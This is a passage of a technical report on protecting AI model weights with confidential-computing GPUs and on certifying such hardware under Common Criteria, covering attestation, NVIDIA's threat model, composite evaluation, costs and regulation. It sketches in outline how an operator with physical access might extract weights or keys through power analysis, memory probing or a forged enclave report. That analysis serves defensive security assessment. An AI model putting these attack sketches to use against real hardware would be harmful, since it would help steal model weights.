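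Blackwell can also encrypt the link to the processor in hardware. Currently, software in the enclave encrypts the data and puts it in a bounce buffer, a shared area of main memory that the GPU can read. Hardware encryption would let the GPU read the enclave's memory directly if the processor and software also support it. Gu, Valdez and colleagues note in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that NVIDIA's driver still relied on the buffer for both generations in early 2026. Direct access would leave less room for software errors, but a compromised GPU could do more damage.

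NVIDIA's newest generation, Vera Rubin, combines 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 processors in one rack. StorageReview calls it the first rack-scale platform with confidential computing across the entire system. NVIDIA reports that manufacturers are already shipping it. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and Lambda among the cloud companies adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing. According to StorageReview, the rack encrypts data on every connection, but this does not establish whether the GPUs also encrypt data stored in HBM4, the new type of memory they use.

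### How the GPU proves what it is

During start-up, the GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to create an attestation key. It uses this key to sign a report containing up to 64 measurements. A verifier program inside the processor's enclave then follows a chain of five certificates back to NVIDIA, checks with an NVIDIA service that none has been revoked, and compares the measurements with reference values. If every check passes, the owner can allow the GPU to start work.

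NVIDIA supplies the fused key, the certificates, the signed firmware, the reference values and the revocation service, so a mistake or a dishonest employee there could undermine several of these at once. An owner can compile the loader and compare its measurement with the expected one, but cannot do the same for the GPU's firmware.

The GPU also depends on the processor, because it cannot run in confidential mode without an enclave such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, and the enclave handles the weights before the GPU does. An attacker who forges the processor's attestation report, as in TEE.fail, also controls the program that is supposed to verify the GPU. The attacker can then receive the key to the weights without a genuine confidential-computing GPU.

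### One block of weights from disk to arithmetic unit

A block of weights passes through eight places on its way to a calculation:

| Location | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | Encrypted with the owner's key | Theft of the key |
| Main processor, while the loader decrypts the block | Access-controlled by the enclave | Flaws in the enclave or loader |
| The enclave's part of main memory | Encrypted, but with repeated ciphertexts | Devices attached to the memory connection |
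| Bounce buffer | Encrypted with a key that the enclave and GPU share | The host can copy the ciphertext |
| Connection to the GPU | Encrypted with the same shared key | Anyone with a tap can copy the ciphertext |
| Copy engine | Access-controlled after decryption | Side-channel attacks on the shared key |
| GPU memory | Access-controlled, not encrypted | Probing inside the chip's package |
| Caches and arithmetic units | Access-controlled, not encrypted | Power use and emissions |

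If the block or a result based on it then moves to another GPU, it is exposed on Hopper's links and encrypted on Blackwell's.

NVIDIA divides physical attacks into basic and sophisticated ones. In their white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur promise protection against basic attacks, such as interposers on the GPU connection and on main memory. Protecting main memory depends on Intel's and AMD's memory encryption, which the TEE.fail attack defeated two months after the paper came out, and NVIDIA cannot fix this in the GPU.

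NVIDIA's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the GPU package to reach the connection between the cores and the memory beside them. Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA leaves this memory unencrypted because it considers such attacks highly impractical. Speed is probably another reason, since at the H100's top memory speed of about 3.2 terabytes per second, the chip would have to encrypt about 200 billion 16-byte blocks every second.

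### What independent researchers could check

Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, had to reconstruct the design from outside. They added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, replaced a standard encryption library with a version that recorded each call, and then compared the results with NVIDIA's patents and white papers. The server had eight H100s, but its software allowed only one to run in confidential mode, so the team could not test the links between GPUs.

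One experiment tested the firewall around the GPU's control registers, the small storage locations that a host uses to configure the chip, by trying to read all 4.2 million possible positions. About 333,000 returned a nonzero value in ordinary mode, compared with only 1,042 in confidential mode. The firewall clearly works, but NVIDIA has not published the function of every register that still returned a nonzero value. The experiment tested only reads, so it does not show which registers a hostile host could change.

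The conference version, presented in 2026, examines six routes between the enclave and the GPU:

| Route | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Management commands | The contents are encrypted, but the headers are readable. By changing them, a host might repeat, skip or reorder commands. |
| Small memory transfers | The data is encrypted, but transfers of 4,096 bytes take noticeably longer than those of up to 256 bytes, so timing may reveal the size. |
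| Reports of memory errors | The reports are encrypted. The host can see when a new one arrives, which is a low risk. |
| Memory shared automatically by processor and GPU | Most of the traffic is encrypted. The channel that sets it up has readable queues, but signatures should stop altered commands. |
| Erasing memory | The commands are signed but readable. The signal that erasure has finished has no protection. |
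| CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on the GPU | The researchers could not verify the protection because the software is closed. |

A small oversight can help an attacker find the headers of the management commands in the server's memory. A table lists the headers' addresses, and its first entry is the table's own address. A hostile host can therefore look for the table by checking whether each memory page starts with that page's own address. A virtual machine with 64 gigabytes of memory, like those in the experiments, has about 17 million pages, few enough to search quickly.

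None of these findings gives an attacker the weights. Most reveal what the GPU is doing, and a few might let the host interfere with it. But the weights travel through CUDA, and the researchers did not have its source code. They saw CUDA request keys for the copy engines and reasonably concluded that it uses them to encrypt weights and program code, as NVIDIA's white paper describes, but they could not confirm that CUDA encrypts everything it should.

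Gu and colleagues also could not establish which of two small processors inside the GPU signs the attestation report, because an NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents differ on this point. They consider the difference harmless, since the owner has to trust both processors, but it illustrates how much less information they had than a smartcard laboratory.

### What the protection costs

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* compares the speed of a Blackwell server with confidential computing on and off. The test used Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion weights, at 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. Confidential computing reduced throughput by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent, averaging 3.9 per cent. NVIDIA advertises 98 per cent of normal performance, but only two of the 14 combinations reached that level.

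Much of the slowdown comes from sending work to the GPU securely. Each launch adds a delay, so the delays add up more for many small tasks than for a few large ones. Attestation normally happens once, at start-up, so it does not slow individual answers. NVIDIA adapted the software that runs the model, so a developer with older software may see a larger slowdown.

A developer with 100,000 accelerators would need about 4,000 more to make up for a loss of 3.9 per cent. At $30,000 each, they would cost about $120 million, a large sum but a modest share of the $3 billion that the original accelerators cost. Buying them would also be much less disruptive than sealing every server in a tamper-responding enclosure.

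### What outside testing covers

The H100 has a FIPS 140-3 Level 2 validation (certificate 5446), according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* by Corsec, the consultancy that helped NVIDIA obtain it. Level 2 relies on visible signs of tampering, which are useful only if somebody inspects the GPU, and a hostile operator would not report them.

The FIPS validation applies to a cryptographic module, whose boundary NVIDIA defines in a public security policy. The boundary could enclose the whole product or only the parts that handle encryption, so a buyer should check whether it includes the memory that holds the weights. Even if it encloses the whole product, FIPS testing does not require testers to look for the easiest way to copy the weights.

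NVIDIA also has experience with Common Criteria, but for software it sells to car makers. sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* records a certification report for this software from February 2026. SGS Brightsight evaluated it at EAL4 with AVA_VAN.3, and the only listed addition to plain EAL4 concerns correcting flaws after sale. The certificate provides no evidence about a data-centre GPU.

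Newer NVIDIA hardware is also going through FIPS validation. The sec-certs *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for the "Vera PSC Cryptographic Module" shows that the module entered the queue in August 2026. Its name suggests that it is part of the Vera processor, not the Rubin GPU.

### Accelerators from Google, Amazon and AMD

Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, TPUs and Trainium, and run them largely in their own data centres. A developer who rents them is therefore usually dealing with one company that both makes the chip and runs the data centre. If that company also signs the attestation, the signature cannot protect the developer against the company itself. An NVIDIA GPU in a rented server at least comes from a company that does not directly control the data centre.

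Amazon has submitted the security engine on its Nitro card for outside testing. The FIPS 140 validation reached its final stage in June 2026, after more than a year in the queue, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. Nitro cards help isolate customers' machines from the rest of the server but do not perform the model's arithmetic, so a certificate for one would not cover the weights inside a Trainium chip.

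Like NVIDIA, AMD sells accelerators to other companies, but it also makes server processors. Its SEV-TIO technology lets an SEV-SNP enclave give a verified device direct access to the enclave's memory. This provides the processor's half of the direct connection that Blackwell is designed to use. The accelerator still has to protect the weights after they arrive, so SEV-TIO support on the processor is not evidence that an attached accelerator is secure.

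### Could a whole GPU pass AVA_VAN.5?

A GPU is a far larger target than the chips that usually pass certification. The H100 has about 80 billion transistors on roughly eight square centimetres of silicon, while a smartcard chip typically measures a few square millimetres. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of management command for the H100. An evaluator would have to test about 25 types a day to cover them in the usual three person-months, even without doing any laser, probing or power-analysis tests.

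The firmware also changes often. NVIDIA distributes much of it with the GPU's driver. Gu and colleagues tested driver versions 550 and 570, and NVIDIA had reached version 595 by the time of its Blackwell speed tests. Each security-relevant update would need at least a review and possibly a new evaluation, so owners might often have to choose between firmware that is certified and firmware that has the latest fixes.

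Anyone with a GPU can practise an attack by loading a model whose weights are public. NVIDIA also provides a development mode that keeps encryption on but re-enables the performance counters, which normal confidential mode disables because they could reveal what a program is doing. The public model and the development mode would probably both count as public samples and add no points to an attack's rating.

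#### Reading the weights from outside

Published attacks have extracted neural networks from GPUs without opening the chip. Gu and colleagues cite *DeepSniffer* (2020), which recovered a network's architecture, and *Hermes Attack* (2021), which reproduced models without losing accuracy. Confidential computing makes such attacks harder by encrypting the traffic they used on the memory and GPU connections, but encryption does not hide the chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. Gu and colleagues also list a 2022 study that used a GPU's emissions to spy on its users.

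Differential power analysis should in principle work on matrix arithmetic as it does on encryption. The attacker guesses one weight, predicts its product with a known input, and tests the prediction against many recordings of the chip's power use. A one-byte weight has only 256 possible values. The analysis takes long because there are so many weights, but the attacker can reuse the same recordings for every weight and divide the work among many computers.

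Noise is a bigger obstacle, because thousands of multiplications happen at once. Suppose 10,000 multipliers work together and each adds the same amount of independent noise. The total noise is 100 times that of one multiplier, so the attacker needs 10,000 times as many recordings. The 250,000 recordings in the earlier power-analysis example would become 2.5 billion. If the GPU repeated the calculation 1,000 times a second, an operator could collect them in 29 days.

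These figures are invented, and a real attack would face other difficulties. The inputs to each layer depend on the weights in the layers before it, so the attacker would have to recover the layers in order, and early errors would spoil later guesses. Still, the calculation suggests that parallel arithmetic would slow a patient operator but might not stop the attack.

Masking would make the attack much harder but would slow the chip down. To hide a matrix *W*, the chip could generate a random matrix *R*, multiply the input by *R* and by *W* − *R* separately, and add the two results. The answer is the same, but neither multiplication uses the real weights. This doubles the arithmetic, and each new mask needs one random number per weight. Masking could halve throughput, compared with a loss of a few per cent from confidential computing.

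The key that protects the weights on their way to the GPU may be easier to extract. Filling an H100's memory means decrypting five billion 16-byte blocks. Even if the eight copy engines share the work equally and each has its own key, each key is used 625 million times, which is 2,500 times the number of recordings in the earlier example. An operator who extracted the keys could decrypt a copy of the traffic from the bounce buffer. NVIDIA's software lets the owner replace keys more often, which would reduce the number of recordings available for each key.

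Nertney and Mandakolathur discuss side-channel attacks only in the sense of access through remote-management hardware, debugging connections and performance counters. They do not mention power analysis or electromagnetic emissions, which a smartcard laboratory would routinely test.

#### Opening the package

An AVA_VAN.5 laboratory would also have to consider opening the GPU's package and probing its memory connection. Gu and colleagues warn that this could easily destroy the chip, but smartcard evaluators expect to lose samples. Using as many as 99 GPUs would add only two points for identification and would cost about $3 million at $30,000 each, which a state could afford.

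Under ENISA's master-key rule, the GPU could then pass only if probing its memory proved "not practical" or if a successful attack depended on closely guarded documents. An evaluator could not rely on NVIDIA's decision to exclude the attack, and would have to try it or give technical reasons why it must fail.

A current GPU would therefore very probably fail AVA_VAN.5 against an operator with physical access. To pass, it would have to resist every practical attack on its unencrypted memory, its arithmetic and its keys, and NVIDIA did not design it to do so. A pass would be more plausible if the security target excluded physical attacks, but the laboratory would still have to examine far more firmware than a smartcard contains. It could find the kind of flaws that Gu and colleagues had to look for without the source code, including any on the CUDA route that carries the weights.

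## Certifying a small security core and building upwards

Laboratories certify a bank card's chip first, then the operating system that runs on it, then the payment application, and each evaluation reuses results from the layer below. For an AI server, this composite approach would mean certifying a small security core at AVA_VAN.5 and then adding the firmware, the enclave and the software in turn. The European Cyber Security Organisation (ECSO, 2022) argues that cloud systems, connected factories and cars are now so complex that they can only be certified as a whole by assembling certified components.

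### From chip to payment card

The Joint Interpretation Library recommends starting with the chip. A laboratory that tested the operating system alone, on an emulator, could learn whether the code is correct, but not whether the finished card leaks its key or resists a laser attack, because those also depend on the chip.

The Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2024) sets out who receives what from the chip's evaluation:

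| Item | Developer of the card's software | Laboratory that evaluates the card | Sponsor of the card's evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security target | Yes | Yes | No |
| User guidance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report on attacks | No | Yes | No |
| Open samples | No | On request | No |

The report on attacks lists the attacks that the chip's laboratory considered, the results of its tests and the points it gave each attack. If the chip can't stop an attack without the software, the report should describe the attack in enough detail for the card's laboratory to repeat it. The software developer never sees this report and has to rely on the user guidance. The chip maker controls who receives the report, so nobody can complete a composite evaluation without the chip maker's cooperation.

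The user guidance becomes binding. Suppose it tells developers to check every PIN twice because a laser pulse can make the chip skip a check. The laboratory evaluating the card must confirm that the operating system does this. If it does not, the developer must show that the card is secure for some other reason. The guidance must also state which attack each instruction prevents, so that developers can tell whether the instruction applies to their product.

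The Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation for Smart Cards and similar devices* (2018), an older and more detailed version of the rules, explains how the laboratory can limit its work by separating the chip functions that the card relies on from those it does not use. If the card signs with the chip's RSA function but never uses its AES encryption, the laboratory can ignore AES. It still has to consider tamper resistance, because that protects the whole card.

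The laboratory then attacks the finished card. Common Criteria also has a method for combining two certified products by examining mainly how they interact, but the combined product can be certified as resistant only to attackers with enhanced-basic attack potential (AVA_VAN.3). A composite evaluation can reach AVA_VAN.5 if the chip is certified to at least the level sought for the card.

### How a flaw in the chip spreads

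The card's certificate covers the chip too, so it depends on the chip's certificate remaining valid. Suppose a chip carries three certified operating systems, and each of those carries four certified payment applications. A flaw in the chip then puts 15 other certificates in doubt. A flaw in one application normally affects only that application's certificate.

Sometimes the laboratory evaluating the card finds a flaw in the chip, for example because attack methods have improved since it received the chip's evaluation results. It reports the flaw to its own certification body, which decides with the chip's certification body whether to reassess the chip.

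The report on attacks can also be at most 18 months old when the card's laboratory submits its own attack results. In a chain of several layers, this limit applies to the oldest report. If that report is older, the certification body needs a reassessment or a statement that the old results still hold. It can demand a reassessment sooner if attacks change substantially.

### A certified core inside a phone processor

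Phone processors are the closest precedent for a GPU. Each is a system on a chip, which combines the main processor, graphics and many other functions on one piece of silicon. Some include a secure subsystem, a small core that has its own processor, memory and sensors and performs the functions of a separate secure element.

Eurosmart (2023) says the lack of a protection profile was a major barrier to the adoption of such cores, so its members wrote one, the *Secure Sub-System in System-on-Chip (3S in SoC) Protection Profile* (certificate number BSI-CC-PP-0117). BSI (2023) certified the first version in March 2022 and the current one in December 2023. The first version (Eurosmart, 2022) lists Qualcomm, Samsung and Xilinx among its developers, along with smartcard companies and laboratories, but not NVIDIA or Intel.

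The current text, Eurosmart's *Secure Sub-System in System-on-Chip (3S in SoC) Protection Profile* (2023), requires at least EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5. The evaluation covers only the core, not the development of the surrounding chip. The core must be isolated from that chip, connect to it in simple, clearly defined ways, and contain all the circuits that control those connections. The surrounding chip supplies the core's power and perhaps its clock signal, so the core has to monitor both for manipulation.

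The profile also covers cores that keep data in outside memory. If that memory has no protection of its own, the core must encrypt the data before sending it out. It must also check that the data it reads back is the latest version, because an attacker could save an old encrypted copy and put it back later. Current server enclaves lack this check, and the DDRop attack exploited that.

A chip maker can reuse a certified core in another chip if the connections, the manufacturing process and the production sites stay the same. GPU makers regularly move to newer manufacturing processes, so they would have to repeat at least part of the evaluation each time.

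Qualcomm has had several generations of its core certified. sec-certs records that BSI renewed the certificate for the core in the Snapdragon 855 in March 2023, at EAL4+ with AVA_VAN.5. The core in the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 is certified at EAL5+ with AVA_VAN.5, and the SPU300, the core in the Snapdragon 8 Gen 5, reached the same level on 9 January 2026. TrustCB's *Certificate* for the SPU300 is valid until January 2031 and claims conformance to the older profile for separate security chips, so a core can evidently be certified without PP-0117.

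*Certification Report Qualcomm Secure Processor Unit SPU300* (Mujal, 2026) puts the laboratory's total testing effort at 40.4 weeks, about three times ENISA's guideline of three person-months for a new chip. Fault attacks took up 45 per cent of the penetration testing, side-channel attacks 54 per cent, and everything else 1 per cent. The laboratory found no exploitable vulnerability.

The SPU300 can store keys where even its own processor cannot read them. The processor can only have the key store encrypt, decrypt or sign data. A GPU's identity key needs this protection, and Qualcomm's certificate shows that such protection can pass AVA_VAN.5 inside a large, modern chip. The certificate does not cover the rest of the Snapdragon or the core's post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist future quantum computers.

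### Caliptra and OpenTitan

A root of trust is the part of a chip that holds its identity key and checks the first software to run. Two well-known projects, Caliptra and OpenTitan, publish their root-of-trust designs for anyone to inspect. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra in 2022 as a core that companies can build into data-centre chips. OpenTitan, which Google launched with partners in 2019, began as a design for a separate security chip.

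Outside specialists have examined parts of both Caliptra and OpenTitan. NCC Group reviewed an early version of Caliptra for Microsoft in 2023. In *SYNFI*, Nasahl and colleagues (2022) used formal analysis to predict how faults would affect OpenTitan's circuits. They found serious weaknesses in its unprotected AES encryption circuit, designed countermeasures and contributed them to the project. Such work improves a design before manufacture, but neither study rated attacks on a finished chip, so neither can replace an AVA_VAN result.

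Certifying the published design once would not certify every chip that uses it. The 3S profile applies to a core with a fixed physical layout, because placement and wiring affect what information the core leaks and where a laser attack would work. Two companies that manufacture Caliptra from the same source code could produce cores that differ in how well they resist attack, so a laboratory would have to test each version by attacking it.

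As with HSMs, making design information public can lower a chip's score. The hardened chip in the laser example would score 28 instead of 32 if its design information were public, and would fail AVA_VAN.5. A manufacturer could recover some of those points by keeping the physical layout secret.

### A layered evaluation for an AI server

An AI server could go through the same process with four layers. The levels in this table are estimates, because nobody has published such an evaluation:

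| Layer | Claim | Evidence the laboratory needs | Level that looks attainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | A thief with the chip on a workbench cannot extract its identity key or make it accept unsigned firmware | Circuit design, source code, open samples, fault and side-channel tests | AVA_VAN.5, including physical attacks |
| GPU firmware and memory isolation | Software on the host cannot read the weights in GPU memory | Source code for the firmware and CUDA, a description of every control register, tests from a hostile host | AVA_VAN.3, perhaps AVA_VAN.4, without physical attacks |
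| CPU enclave | The operator's software cannot read or change what the enclave holds | Firmware source code, tests from a hostile hypervisor | AVA_VAN.3, perhaps AVA_VAN.4, without physical attacks |
| Inference software | Only the model's answers leave the enclave | Source code, matching independent builds, attacks through prompts and from the host | AVA_VAN.3, higher for a small loader |

The first estimate is based on Qualcomm's core, and the others are more speculative. NVIDIA's car software has passed AVA_VAN.3, which suggests that the company could supply the necessary evidence for a large product. A higher level is possible in principle if the security target excludes physical attacks, but the laboratory would have to search much more code than a smartcard contains. If physical attacks were included, the enclave would do far worse, judging by the low scores for TEE.fail.

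Each layer would come with binding instructions for the layer above it. For example, the root of trust's guidance might require the firmware to measure every program before starting it. The GPU firmware's guidance might require the inference software to refuse to use a GPU in development mode and to replace encryption keys after a set amount of data. The laboratory evaluating each layer would check that its developer had followed the instructions for the layer below. Anthropic is considering further safeguards for the program that loads its models, including a limit on outgoing data from servers that hold unencrypted weights. A laboratory could test such a limit as part of the top layer.

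A composite product also cannot be certified at a higher level than the part it builds on, so software on an AVA_VAN.3 GPU could reach at most AVA_VAN.3, even if the root of trust had passed AVA_VAN.5. A buyer should therefore be wary of a server advertised as "containing an AVA_VAN.5 core".

In a server, the GPU and the main processor each have a root of trust, and the inference software depends on both, so the layers do not form a simple stack as they do in a bank card. Thiergart and colleagues note that Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks depend on the processor's enclave, so a weak enclave would undermine a well-tested GPU. They point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator controls its own memory isolation and the owner does not have to trust the main processor. This design would remove one layer from the evaluation.

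The 18-month limit would make timing difficult. Suppose the root of trust's report is ready in month 0, the GPU firmware takes another nine months and the inference software another six. The final attack results would arrive in month 15, only three months before the limit. A four-month delay would send the root of trust back for reassessment or at least confirmation. Firmware updates would cause further delays, because the firmware's certification body would have to assess each change before the software's could.

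### Why the weights remain exposed

A certified core could protect a GPU's identity and still leave the weights readable. Suppose the core proves the GPU's identity, receives the key to the weights and passes it to the copy engines, which decrypt the weights into GPU memory. The operator then opens the package and reads the weights from memory with a probe. The core's certificate is still accurate, because the core's secrets were not exposed and it reported the correct firmware.

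The core cannot protect the weights by itself. If it could decrypt 100 megabytes per second, it would be more than 30,000 times slower than an H100's memory. Even a faster core would have to send the decrypted weights to arithmetic units spread across the whole chip. The key to the weights also has to reach the copy engines, so it cannot stay in the core as the identity key does. A direct connection could keep software from reading the key on the way, but the copy engines would still be outside the certified boundary.

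CEN-CENELEC (2025) warns manufacturers about a similar gap under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The Act applies to the full product over its entire life, while a Common Criteria certificate may cover only part of it.

The core would still block the route that TEE.fail opened to the weights. If the attestation key stayed inside a core with its own memory, a device on the main memory connection could not record it. A thief could no longer buy a server, extract the key at home and use it to request weights from elsewhere. The thief would have to attack a machine that was due to receive the weights, which guards or tamper sensors might help protect. But the core signs the measurements it receives, so an attacker who can falsify those measurements can still obtain a genuine signature on a false report.

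### Simplifying the whole machine

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes making the rest of the system simple enough to secure as well. The proposed facilities would run trained models at SL5, the security level meant to stop the most capable states. They would have only the functions they need, from the overall concept down to the circuits. RAND would divide the system into strictly separated parts, connect them through one-way data diodes, and use formal verification (mathematical proof) for the protocols between them.

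A diode makes remote control difficult because an intruder who sends a command in cannot receive a reply by the same route. But users need the model's answers, so at least one route must lead out. A compromised machine could send weights through that route unless a separate device limited or inspected the traffic.

RAND accepts severe restrictions in return: limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. It therefore recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. A commercial developer that updates its inference software often, or lets its model search the web, would find them hard to use. The facilities also protect only trained models, so the developer would need other protection during training.

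In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. It now says developers can build these facilities with proven technologies, although it still recommends detailed design and prototypes first. The narrower purpose helps explain the change, because a facility that only runs finished models can leave out most of what researchers need.

The restrictions would also make certification easier. A certificate stays relevant for longer when the software doesn't change, and a laboratory can examine a few functions much more closely than thousands of GPU commands. Some data diodes already have AVA_VAN.5 certificates.

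Formal verification has been too expensive for most products. The proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of roughly 10,000 lines, took 20 person-years. At that rate, a million lines of GPU firmware would take 2,000 person-years. AI systems that write machine-checkable proofs could reduce this work, but removing unneeded functions reduces it directly, because there is less code to verify.

A proof also covers only a particular property. A proof that GPU firmware never makes a memory error would rule out a common type of flaw, but it would not show that the firmware never sends weights to the wrong place. Someone would have to state that requirement precisely and prove it separately.

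Software proofs also normally assume that the hardware works as specified. A laser that makes a chip skip an instruction breaks that assumption. A proof that Infineon's signing code always produced the right answer would not have revealed EUCLEAK, because the code leaked information through its timing while producing correct answers. Even a fully verified server would need laboratory tests for fault and side-channel attacks.

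A developer that controls its own building could combine a simplified server with a certified core and rely on guards to keep probes away from GPU memory. On a rented machine, simpler software would leave the operator fewer flaws to exploit remotely, but it would not stop the operator from opening the GPU.

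## Who would test, pay for and require certified AI hardware

Smartcard makers pay for evaluations mainly because many of their customers will not buy uncertified products. Eurosmart (2019) lists regulation, customers' demands and marketing as the motives for certifying a product and calls only marketing voluntary. No comparable law or buyer appears to require a high-level evaluation of AI accelerators yet.

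### Why smartcard makers certify

Payment networks create the demand for certified bank cards, and their joint standards body, EMVCo, has rules meant to keep a card secure for more than nine years. Governments create the demand for certified passports and identity cards. Applus+ Laboratories' *MK Smart strengthens its eID portfolio with Common Criteria certification* describes a card maker that extended its payment-card operating system to identity documents. Its Common Criteria certificate lets the company take part in identity programmes, where EAL4+ and EAL5+ are widely recognised. EU law also requires a certified device for qualified electronic signatures, which have the same legal effect as handwritten ones.

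These buyers help decide what laboratories test. Eurosmart notes that banks, mobile operators and payment schemes write some of the protection profiles, so the companies that would bear a loss can include the threats that concern them. Rival manufacturers share attack methods through the JHAS expert group, which is in their common interest because a method that breaks one company's chip may soon break another's.

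High volumes spread the cost of evaluation. A 2020 presentation by Bartsch, published by ENISA, counts more than 3,000 Common Criteria certificates and more than 200 billion certified items over 20 years, or roughly 67 million items per certificate. At that average, a €1 million evaluation adds about 1.5 cents to the cost of each item.

### What an evaluation costs

Published prices vary widely, and sources seldom give the AVA_VAN level they apply to. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2017) includes estimates from interviews with manufacturers and certification authorities. More recent timetables come from companies that sell evaluation services, such as the Spanish firm jtsec and the Hungarian laboratory in QIMA's *Common Criteria in 2026*.

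| Evaluation | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1, for a video surveillance system in Italy | About €20,000 | About 6 months |
| CSPN, a lighter French scheme | About €80,000 | 6 to 9 months |
| Common Criteria, level not stated | €500,000 | More than a year |
| Smart meter | About 1 million, presumably euros | Not stated |
| EAL4, jtsec's plan | Not stated | 27 working weeks, including preparation |
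| EAL4+, QIMA's offer | Not stated | Within 4 months |

The shorter timetables are a poor guide to AVA_VAN.5. jtsec's plan allows seven weeks for vulnerability analysis, but the laboratory that evaluated Qualcomm's SPU300 security core put 40.4 weeks of effort into testing. If an evaluator costs €1,500 a day, that testing alone would cost about €300,000. A total of €500,000 to €1 million therefore seems plausible for a small core at AVA_VAN.5, excluding the maker's own costs. Eurosmart considers the evaluation fee much smaller than the cost of building the protections and preparing the evidence.

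A whole GPU would cost more to evaluate, but the cost would still be small compared with the price of the hardware. If the evaluation cost €20 million and the maker sold a million GPUs, it would add €20 to each GPU, which costs about $30,000. Skilled staff and time are likely to be harder to find than the money.

### Who could require it

A large AI developer could require certified hardware in its purchase contracts. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, reports from an October 2025 workshop that NVIDIA began researching confidential-computing GPUs six years earlier because one customer asked for them. A Google representative at the workshop said that more demand might lead the company to plan the same feature for its TPUs. But a developer has less bargaining power when accelerators are scarce, and it may need certified chips from several makers, because a thief can target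 the weakest. Anthropic, for example, uses chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon.

Cloud companies buy accelerators in large numbers, so they also have influence over manufacturers. However, a developer may want protection from the cloud company itself, so these companies have less reason to pay for tests of attacks by the machine's operator. They might still pay for such tests to win customers who would otherwise refuse to put their weights on rented machines.

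Insurers could reward certification with lower premiums. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) cites studies suggesting that certified businesses pay less for cyber insurance. It also cites a 15 per cent fall in premiums between 2023 and 2025, which it attributes to better security practices. These figures concern companies' general security, not their chips. A 15 per cent discount on a $10 million annual premium would save $1.5 million, enough to evaluate a small core. But the developer would receive the discount, while the chip maker normally pays the laboratory. Insurers also have no useful record of weight thefts for calculating premiums.

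Export authorities have a stronger reason to care about physical attacks, because exported hardware may be housed where local staff or the host government might try to steal the model weights. The US AI Exports Program, set up under Executive Order 14320, promotes packages of American chips, data centres and models. Applicants must describe how they will secure the models, but elsiejang1 points out that the programme lacks specific guidance on hardware. In December 2025 elsiejang1 submitted a comment to the government on how accelerator-level confidential computing bears on the programme. Requiring a certificate would go further, and could conflict with the programme's aim of selling American technology quickly.

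Defence buyers are closest to imposing a requirement. A US law of 18 December 2025 requires the defence secretary to develop a security framework for the department's AI, weighing the costs of each requirement against its benefits, according to the summary in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The wording quoted in Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) covers physical security as well as cybersecurity. According to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*, the department must then add the framework to its procurement rules and to CMMC, its system for assessing contractors. The framework would bind companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department.

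The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* also describes Section 1512, which requires a separate policy on risks such as counterfeit parts and unauthorised access. Neither section requires smartcard-style certification. The department could include an AVA_VAN level in the Section 1513 framework, but CMMC assesses contractors, so testing individual chips would be new to the programme.

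In January 2026, the European Commission considered three options for reforming certification. Two would keep it voluntary. The third would oblige about 16,700 organisations in essential sectors to certify their own security practices, not the accelerators they use. Where certification is voluntary, the Commission expects companies to compare its cost with the revenue from tenders they could win. A public buyer could therefore create demand for certified accelerators by requiring certification in a tender, without a new law.

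### NIST's guidance on accelerators

A contract or tender needs a common description of what the hardware should do, and elsiejang1 argues that NIST has not provided one for accelerators. NIST's IR 8320 reports on hardware-enabled security cover server platforms, software containers, machine identities and, most recently, processor enclaves. NIST last updated its confidential-computing guidance in February 2023, five months before NVIDIA shipped its first confidential-computing GPUs.

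That was the position in early 2026, and it may have changed since. NIST's data-centre security workshop in July included talks on proposals for SL3 and SL5, so the agency has at least begun to discuss the problem. New guidance would give buyers shared terms for key management and attestation on accelerators, but a laboratory would still have to test whether a particular GPU resists attack.

### Which countries recognise a certificate

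The worldwide agreement on recognising certificates generally covers only certificates up to EAL2. Its members also have no common obligation to evaluate smartcards in the European way. CCDB's *Smartcard Evaluation* (2010), published for the worldwide community, is classed as guidance, so members need not recognise each other's application of it.

European countries went further under an agreement called SOG-IS. According to Secura's *Common Criteria for Software and Embedded Products*, a certificate kept its original level in other member countries, though interviewees in the Commission's 2017 document put the limit at EAL4 for most products and EAL7 in specific domains. Smartcards are one of those domains, so other member countries could recognize their high-level certificates.

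CCLab's *Common Criteria EAL4+* says that the EU's certification scheme, the EUCC, took effect at the end of February 2025 and that the old national schemes have been phased out. BSI (2026) says that EU law reserves certification at the scheme's "high" assurance level to national authorities. The Commission estimates that supervising an entirely new scheme would take about five staff per country, at €282,500 a year, and more in countries that issue high-level certificates. New schemes have taken four to four and a half years to develop, so writing a protection profile for AI hardware under the EUCC would probably be quicker.

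The US scheme, by contrast, has dropped assurance levels, according to Patel. sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* shows one consistent example, a Cisco product that the scheme certified in 2025 with no EAL and only AVA_VAN.1, though one product does not establish a policy. The Common Criteria Portal also lists some products certified by Canada, South Korea and the Netherlands as "PP Compliant", meaning that they meet a protection profile, instead of showing an EAL.

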